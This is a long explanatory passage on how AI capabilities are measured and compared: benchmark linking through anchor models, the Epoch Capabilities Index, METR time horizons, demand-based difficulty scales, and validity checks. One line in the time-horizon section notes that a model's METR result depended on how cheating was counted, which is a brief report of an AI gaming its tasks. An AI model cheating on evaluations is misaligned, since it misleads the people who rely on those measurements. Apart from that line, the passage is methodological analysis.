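Equal practice does not distort the comparison. If practice for test 1 had helped A as much as X, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the true gap between A and B would again be 0.85 units, because practice that helps every system by the same amount has the same effect on the scores as an easier test. Practice also cancels out if it helps the anchor equally on both tests. Practice is likely to be unequal, and so to distort the comparison, when one test has been public for years and the other is new.

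Using more anchors reduces the effect of a single gamed one. If nine reliable anchors place test 2 at 0.44 units above test 1 and a gamed one places it at 0.85 above, the average is only 0.04 units too high, and the outlier is easy to spot. But if all ten had practised on the older test, their estimates would agree and all be wrong. Testers should also avoid anchors that score near the top, because a rise from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds by 0.70, compared with 0.04 for a rise from 50% to 51%. A few leaked or wrongly marked items could therefore badly distort the link between the tests.

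### Opponents in place of tests

Chess players and chatbots get their ratings in much the same way. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, puts an opponent in the place of the test:

chance that B beats A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(B's strength − A's strength)))

Two systems that have never competed against each other can be compared through a common opponent. If A beats X in 60% of their contests and B beats X in 75%, their odds against X are 1.5 and 3. B's odds against A should be 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, so B should win two-thirds of the time. On the usual scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, B's rating is about 120 points higher than A's.

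If A has played only X, B has played only Y, and X has played Y, the same calculation can compare A with B through that chain of games, though each link adds some error. If no chain of opponents connects two groups of players, nobody can tell which group is stronger. Some chess websites also rate puzzles, counting each attempt at a puzzle as a game against it, which shows how similar the two methods are.

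These links hold only while conditions stay similar, which was one of the criticisms of Chatbot Arena's ratings. A single rating for each chatbot also can't represent a cycle of wins. If chatbot A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the rating model scores all three equally and predicts an even contest for every pair.

### A scale built from 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to link AI benchmarks using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, while the other scores came from outside sources with different harnesses. The researchers left out models with fewer than four scores. They treated each benchmark as one large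 question with partial credit, because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual items.

A computer program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts all the scores, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the squared errors, with a small penalty for extreme values. The researchers also had to fix the size of a unit, because doubling every slope and halving every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They set both the unit and the zero point by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

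On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, and the median was 0.54, so the trend doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

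The rate also seems to have changed. The best fit with two straight lines has a break in April 2024, when progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the researchers recommend it only for flagging possible changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the index that grew out of the paper and dates a 90% acceleration to the same month. It compares this with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, though that came six months later.

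Estimates of ability at the top of the scale depend on uncertain estimates of test difficulty. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and it is hard to judge a test's difficulty from low scores, so the researchers think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

They also looked for signs of gaming by comparing each model's ability on nine recent benchmarks that leading companies had reported at least once with its ability on ten that none had reported. Ability was on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress, and chance could explain the difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the test could easily miss gaming. A company can tune a model to a benchmark without reporting the result, and if practice had helped every model equally, the fit would have given the practised benchmarks lower difficulties instead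 of the models higher abilities.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI keeps the scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. One unit in the original paper therefore equals between 24 and 29 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used.

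The index now uses a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which keeps out models known only from tests that were far too easy or too hard for them. The two reference models have no margin of error because their values are fixed by definition.

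GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The formula converts an eight-point lead back into scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 166, Astra should score 50%. Fable 5.2 should score about 84% if the benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, and 65% if it has the same slope as WeirdML. A two-point lead, like Astra's over Fable 5.1, is much less certain. For Gemini 3 Pro, with a value of 154, Epoch AI gives an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Values can also change slightly when new results are added, even for a model whose own scores haven't changed, so comparisons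 are more reliable within the same edition of the index.

Values from another organisation's version of a scale may not be comparable with the original's. The web page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks with the public ones, which is a milder form of the missing-anchor problem, so a model's value on Anthropic's scale can't be read as a value on Epoch AI's.

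### How well the links hold

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked two links, each between an old test and its successor. The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and both links rest on very few systems. For each link, Costa plotted the systems' results on the new test against their results on the old one and measured the slope of the line, which is different from a benchmark's own slope. A slope of 1 means the new test shifts every result by the same amount, so a tester can link the two tests by adding a constant. Any other slope means the new test stretches or squeezes the differences between systems.

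METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1 in January 2026. Seven systems had results on both versions, and the slope of the new results against the old on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If one system's horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it would be about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Joining old and new results into one series without correcting for this would make progress appear to speed up at the join, even if nothing about the systems had changed. Leaving out any one of the seven systems gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result does not depend on any single system, but the confidence interval only just excludes 1.

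The other link connects MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options and more need for reasoning. Six systems had taken both. The slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores:

| Scale for the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit, a similar curve based on the normal distribution | 1.043 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

A change in difficulty alone can produce seemingly contradictory results like these. If a new test lowers every system's log-odds by exactly 1, two systems that scored 70% and 85% on the old test would score about 46% and 68% on the new one. Their log-odds are as far apart as before, so the slope is 1. In raw percentages, the gap grows from 15 points to 21, a slope of 1.4, and for the logarithm of the percentage the slope is about 2. Someone looking at raw percentages would think the new test separated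 the systems better, although only its difficulty changed.

The choice between percentage points and log-odds also affects the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues. On the new pictures, the best model's accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points and AlexNet's by 12.5, which seemed to be evidence against overfitting. In log-odds, the best model's accuracy fell more than AlexNet's, by 0.62 against 0.50. Two models out of dozens are too few to raise the question of overfitting again, and harder pictures may still explain both drops. But the claim that later models lost less accuracy holds only in percentage points.

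With only six systems, the log-odds slope of 0.976 between MMLU and MMLU-Pro has a confidence interval from 0.793 to 1.159, which is too wide to establish that a simple shift links the two tests. Costa calculates that links of this size would reliably reveal only a departure of about 25% from a slope of 1. Detecting a departure of 10% would take about 23 systems for the MMLU link and 31 for the METR link, if the new systems were as noisy and as spread out in ability as the present ones. If their abilities were twice as widely spread, a quarter as many systems would give about the same precision.

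Costa lists several limitations. The method assumes the old scores contain no error, but they do, and this tends to make a slope look smaller than it is. MMLU-Pro also differs in content from MMLU, so comparing them is more of a stress test than a link between two forms of one exam.

### One number for many abilities

The most obvious objection to a common scale is that no single number can describe a system that is good at some things and bad at others. Lee reports that Astra's ECI score was a record 170 when Epoch AI used only mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1, so which of the two is better depends on the work.

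Ho and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared actual scores with those predicted from general ability. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from pictures, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in scores. The first is close to general ability. He named the second "Claudiness", meaning skill at coding and weakness in vision and mathematics.

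A specialised anchor can also bias the links between tests. If test 1 measures coding, test 2 measures mathematics, and the anchor is unusually good at coding, test 2 will look harder than it is, and the systems that took it will look better than they are. An anchor that practised on test 1 causes the same error. Using anchors from several companies should reduce the error from specialisation, since their strengths differ.

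One number still predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This may be partly because companies have been improving their models at everything at once. Newer models are better at both coding and mathematics, so scores in the two are correlated, but improving only coding wouldn't necessarily raise mathematics scores. Highly specialised models could be an exception to the pattern, and Epoch AI warns that they may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

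### Benchmarks that count twice

An index also depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes. For example, a simplified index might average a model's abilities across benchmarks. Model P has an ability of 170 in mathematics and 164 in coding, while model Q has 165 and 168. With one benchmark for each subject, P leads 167 to 166.5. Adding two more coding benchmarks puts Q ahead, 167.25 to 165.5, even though neither model has changed.

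Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its influence on the fit without adding any information.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) measured the effect and tried to correct it. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. Models moved an average of 5.9 places when they averaged standardised scores, and 1.9 places when they first put the scores on a common scale with item response curves.

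Their correction uses a language model to compare benchmark descriptions and gives less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions closely resemble many others. An original and four copies then together count as roughly one benchmark. This cut the average movement to 0.6 places, although the largest was still 44.

The correction can backfire when results are missing. If a model has a result for the original benchmark but none for the four copies, that benchmark gets only about a fifth of its intended weight for that model. When models had results for only a quarter of the copies, the average movement was 0.76 places with the correction and 0.68 without it. Lin and Lin reduced this to 0.15 by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it had results.

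Double counting therefore seems to be a fairly small problem for the ranking as a whole once the scores are on a common scale. An average movement of two places among 354 would matter mainly to companies competing for first place. The correction didn't improve the scale's predictions of results on other benchmarks, but adding more benchmarks did, even though many overlapped. Two similar tests with different questions give two measurements, so an index that discards one loses information. Deciding how much coding should count compared with mathematics is harder, and no statistical method can settle it.

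### What a unit means

Epoch AI says an ECI value is meaningful only when compared with other models' values. It also says the scale is linear, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. This second claim is much stronger, and the scores alone can't support it.

The equal steps on the ability scale come from the choice of the logistic curve. If a researcher stretched the upper part of the scale to twice its length and reshaped the curves to match, the predicted scores would be the same, but a ten-point gain at the top would become a twenty-point gain. Ho and colleagues tried one alternative, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It predicted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

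The choice of scale affects claims that progress is speeding up, because a steady rise on one scale can become an accelerating rise if the scale is stretched unevenly. A sudden break in the trend is safer evidence, because smooth stretching multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. However, fitting two straight lines will also produce a break when the curve bends gradually.

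People's impressions of progress can differ from the measurements. On the scale that includes older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, but many users felt that the earlier step was larger. The researchers suggest that the step to GPT-5 was less noticeable because many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they also warn that their data on GPT-3 are limited.

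The units are usually clearer when translated into something else. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* converts a value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, and the paper also relates ability to METR's time horizons. Ranking models doesn't require units. If Fable 5.2 is above Astra on the logistic scale, stretching the scale won't change that.

### Anchors that cannot have practised

Tests whose tasks keep changing would benefit most from a sound link. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) collects tasks from headhunters and marketing firms as the work comes in, and proposes an index that would keep scores comparable as the tasks change. Such an index needs anchors that developers cannot prepare for the new tasks.

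A model with downloadable weights can link two tests, because a tester can keep a copy that nobody can alter or withdraw. If the tester writes both sets of tasks after the model's release, the model can't have trained on either. It may have trained on tasks in the same general format, but that would help it about equally on both sets, so it would have little effect on the link. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of such models repeatedly. None of the 35 open-weight models in his audit had a METR time horizon, so testers had not widely adopted this approach, at least in that record.

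The same models would be poor anchors for an old public benchmark. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models fit them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. A model fitted this way could make the old test look easier than it is, as X did.

Even clean anchors eventually have to be replaced, because testers set harder tasks as the best systems improve, until the old anchors score close to zero. If each set has 1,000 tasks and a single anchor scores 50% on the first set and 30% on the second, each link has a standard error of about 0.09 units. After ten such links, the standard error is about 0.3 units if the errors are independent. Errors that are always in the same direction add up faster. If every new anchor has practised slightly more for the older of its two tests, and this shifts each link by 0.05 units, the scale will be off by 0.5 units after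 ten links, which is nearly a year of progress on the scale of the Rosetta Stone paper.

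## Rating tasks by human effort and by the abilities they demand

A tester who has no reliable anchor can still estimate how hard a new task is before any AI system tries it. The simplest way is to time skilled people doing it. If they take 15 minutes on one task and eight hours on another, the second is probably harder. The tester can then put next year's tasks on the same scale as this year's, even if no system takes both sets. But this works only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, which linking through anchors does not assume.

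### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is the best-known scale of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Finding a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The method has three steps:

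1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.
2. The AI system attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. A computer program fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so a four-hour task is one step harder than a two-hour task. The curve is the one from item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty and the horizon in place of ability. The program estimates only the horizon and the slope from the AI results, because the human times already set the difficulties.

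Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance means odds of 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Chance of success | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 35% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours |
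| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 71 seconds |

Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so anyone who needed reliable work would have seen little progress.

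The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success threshold does not show whether a system is reliable, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Both points are fair. Two faulty tasks in a hundred would keep a perfect system from reaching 99%.

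The horizon describes how long the task would take a person, not how long a system can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

### The series and how fast it doubles

Rounded estimates for six models show how much the horizon has grown. The GPT-2 estimate comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the others come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

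| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Growth has since been faster. In the table, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

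*How to game the METR plot* argues that the method itself almost guarantees such a trend, because on a logistic curve, solving one more task is enough to put a new model on the line. When few tasks are as long as a model's horizon, solving one more can multiply the estimate, which is a good reason to distrust any single point. But the curve doesn't determine when a model that solves one more task will appear, so it can't by itself produce a steady doubling time over six years.

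A more serious problem is that the same proportional increase in human time may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

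This makes the recent acceleration harder to dismiss. Between GPT-4 and o1, the best models crossed most of the flat stretch, so horizons should have grown unusually fast for a given gain in ability. But horizons grew more slowly in that period than they did afterwards, so the flat stretch can't explain the later speed-up and may make it look smaller than it was.

### Where the scale runs out

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. It has few tasks left that the best models usually fail. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended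 on how METR counted cheating.

The human times are least reliable in the same range. METR (2026) measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Timing three attempts at a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, would cost about $75,000 at $150 an hour. Some of those attempts would be wasted, since people succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues recorded on tasks longer than about a minute.

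Marcus points out that the suite can still measure much longer horizons at 80% success. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is within the suite's range. METR could therefore track the 80% horizon for longer than the 50% horizon, though the estimates would soon depend on the same long tasks with estimated times.

METR has since extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results on skills needed for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the update added much longer tasks, again with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6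 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation might take a person a week, but that does not make the task comparable to a week-long programming task.

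### Whose hours count

METR times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions as the AI and usually know nothing else about the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

Measurements of how long a task takes depend heavily on who is timed. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour time horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for someone who knew the code well.

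Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that a very small and biased sample of people makes the results almost meaningless. This is too strong for the trend, because if all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

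METR's averages also leave out failed attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer than a colleague who finished in four, so excluding that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors that affect short and long tasks differently are more serious, because they change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, whose makers had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. METR's measured times could contain the opposite error. If its best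 people tended to get the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

### Counting moves or money

Human effort can also set the pass mark, as in ARC-AGI-3, which squares the ratio of human to AI moves. If the human needed ten moves, the scores for a level are:

| AI moves | Score |
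|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Squaring the ratio of human moves to system moves makes differences near the human level look much bigger than differences further away. If the human takes 10 moves, a system gains three points by halving its moves from 100 to 50, but 75 points by halving them from 20 to 10. Squaring also penalises slow success heavily. If all levels count equally, a system that completes every level with twice the human's moves scores 25%, the same as one that matches the human on a quarter of the levels and fails the rest. Without squaring, the first system would score 50% and the second would still score 25%.

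The formula's human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. Someone who needs 1.4 times as many moves as that player scores only 51%, which helps to explain why OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48%. A machine that scores 50% may therefore be about as efficient as an ordinary person.

METR has also tried measuring effort in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between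 zero and $3,300.

This method gives credit for partial progress and doesn't need a pass mark, so it could suit open-ended work whose results can be measured. However, the human side of the comparison is weakly supported, because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an estimate by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Describing what a task demands

A task may take a person two hours because it needs specialist knowledge, long calculations or careful reading, and these can be very different obstacles for a machine. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each item on 18 scales instead of by human time. The scales include attention, several kinds of reasoning, understanding other people's minds and five fields of knowledge. One scale rates how unusual the item is, since a system may answer a familiar question from memory. A written guide for each scale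 describes the items at each level, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (extreme demand).

Rating thousands of items on 18 scales was impractical for people, so the researchers had GPT-4o apply the guides and compared a sample of its ratings with human judgments. GPT-4o rated about 16,000 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The researchers then tested 15 language models on these items. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities make up its profile.

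A made-up example with three of the scales shows how a profile can predict success:

| | Applied knowledge | Quantitative reasoning | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands of a tax question | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Abilities of system P | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Abilities of system Q | 2 | 5 | 4 |

P will probably pass this question because it meets every demand. Q will probably fail because it doesn't know enough about tax, even though it has the higher average.

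The researchers trained a statistical program to predict each model's passes and failures, using only each item's ratings as input. It predicted results better than programs that used the text of the questions did, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, put the accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is less impressive if a model passes most items, because always predicting a pass would be right 75% of the time for a model that passes 75% of them.

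A tester can rate a new item in seconds this way, without human raters. But GPT-4o, the rater, was also one of the 15 models tested, and it may misjudge items that are too hard for it. For example, it might underrate an open mathematical problem stated in one simple-looking line. A newer rater might also give different ratings, which would shift the scale for reasons unrelated to the systems being tested. Testers can limit this by keeping the old rater or by having the new one rate the old items again.

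### When people and machines disagree

Many tasks are hard for people and easy for machines, or the reverse. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly. GPT-6 Astra has settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, but leading models still make mistakes about which coffee mugs in a photograph are steaming. ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that differ in difficulty for people and machines, so no measure of human effort could have predicted the first scores on a new edition.

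Large differences also appear within a single field. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The difference between kinds of work was larger. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. At the rate the first two figures suggest, tasks would have to become about 40 times longer for success to fall that much. Length may still explain some of the difference, because the two kinds of work may not take people equally long.

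Defenders of the time horizon can reply that a strong correlation is enough, even with many exceptions. In METR's original tasks, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

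The correlation is strong partly because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate tasks that far apart. Within Fithian's flat stretch, human time barely predicts which tasks are harder for a machine.

For a forecaster, the exceptions matter less because they partly cancel out over many tasks. Suppose that, among tasks that take people equally long, a task's difficulty for AI typically differs from the average by three doublings. With 100 randomly chosen tasks, the error in the average is about 0.3 doublings, or 23%. With five, it is about 1.3 doublings, a factor of 2.5. But the errors cancel only if new tasks come from the same mixture as the old ones. If next year's set contains more work that requires judgment, the horizon may fall even though the systems have improved. METR expects horizons across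 all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon for software cannot be used as the horizon for office work in general.

Timing people also doesn't stop developers from training their systems on similar tasks. A four-hour task still counts as four hours after a system has been trained on hundreds like it, so the training shows up as a longer time horizon. To keep this effect out of the estimate, testers would have to write new tasks and time people on them, which costs more for longer tasks.

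## Checking a measure against real work and combining measures

A test with unseen tasks of known difficulty can still predict little about useful work. Suppose a firm tests AI systems on short tax questions, each with one right answer, while its accountants spend most of their time tracking down missing receipts. The system with the best score may not help the accountants most.

Predictive validity is how well scores forecast results that matter outside the test, such as the share of tax returns a firm can file without corrections. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it claims to measure. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, a vocabulary test might predict which job applicants will make good accountants, because careful readers do well at both, but it would stop predicting this if applicants started memorising word lists.

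### How to check validity

To check a test's predictive validity, a tester gives several systems the test, then gives them real jobs and sees whether the higher scorers do better work. If the systems were released over a span of three years, both the scores and the work will probably improve with release date, so the two will correlate strongly even if the test has little to do with the job. Comparing systems released within a few months of each other is a stricter check.

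Showing that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, takes several kinds of evidence. The tasks should cover all the important parts of that quality, and the scores should agree more closely with other tests of it than with tests of something else. If scores on a reasoning test follow scores on reading tests more closely than scores on other reasoning tests, the test is probably measuring reading. A tester can also remove the need for a skill that the test isn't meant to measure. The school mathematics problems in GSM8k are meant to test reasoning but also require arithmetic. If a model scores much higher with a calculator, arithmetic was lowering its score.

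*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. That person should state the conclusion, list its assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion accordingly. One of its examples is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers built models to predict events in young people's lives. All the models did badly, and some researchers wondered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that, they would first have to rule out other causes, such as too small a sample or missing information. A low AI score needs the same care, since a small budget or a poor harness may have caused it.

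### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark, and they answered a set of questions about each one.

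| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) covered contested qualities such as harmlessness. Developers also reused existing material for many benchmarks without checking whether it suited the purpose. For example, an exam that students sit without calculators has numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so it would be a poor test of how well a model handles large numbers.

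A benchmark with some of these gaps can still support a narrow claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8k generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. Their figures are approximate, because a single expert judged most of the papers. When a second expert judged 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review may also miss benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review.

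### Code that passes its tests

Programming provides some of the best evidence on predictive validity, because the maintainers of open-source projects routinely decide whether to merge proposed changes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, but when METR's staff examined 15 of its submissions, they judged that none was ready to merge.

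Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish one of them, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. The agent's work was therefore of some use, but less than passing the tests suggested. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and the agent might have done better with instructions written for those projects.

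In a later, larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI solutions, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already merged, and they weren't told who had written each solution. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

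After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

The 68% baseline comes from 47 solutions, so it has a standard error of about seven points, which METR did not include in its margins of error. If the true baseline were 61% or 75%, the adjusted rate for the model in the example would be 56% or 45%, respectively. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the automatic tests. OpenAI's audit found that many of those tests are too strict, which would make the gap look larger than it is. But when METR had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 tasks, they found a valid solution to only one task.

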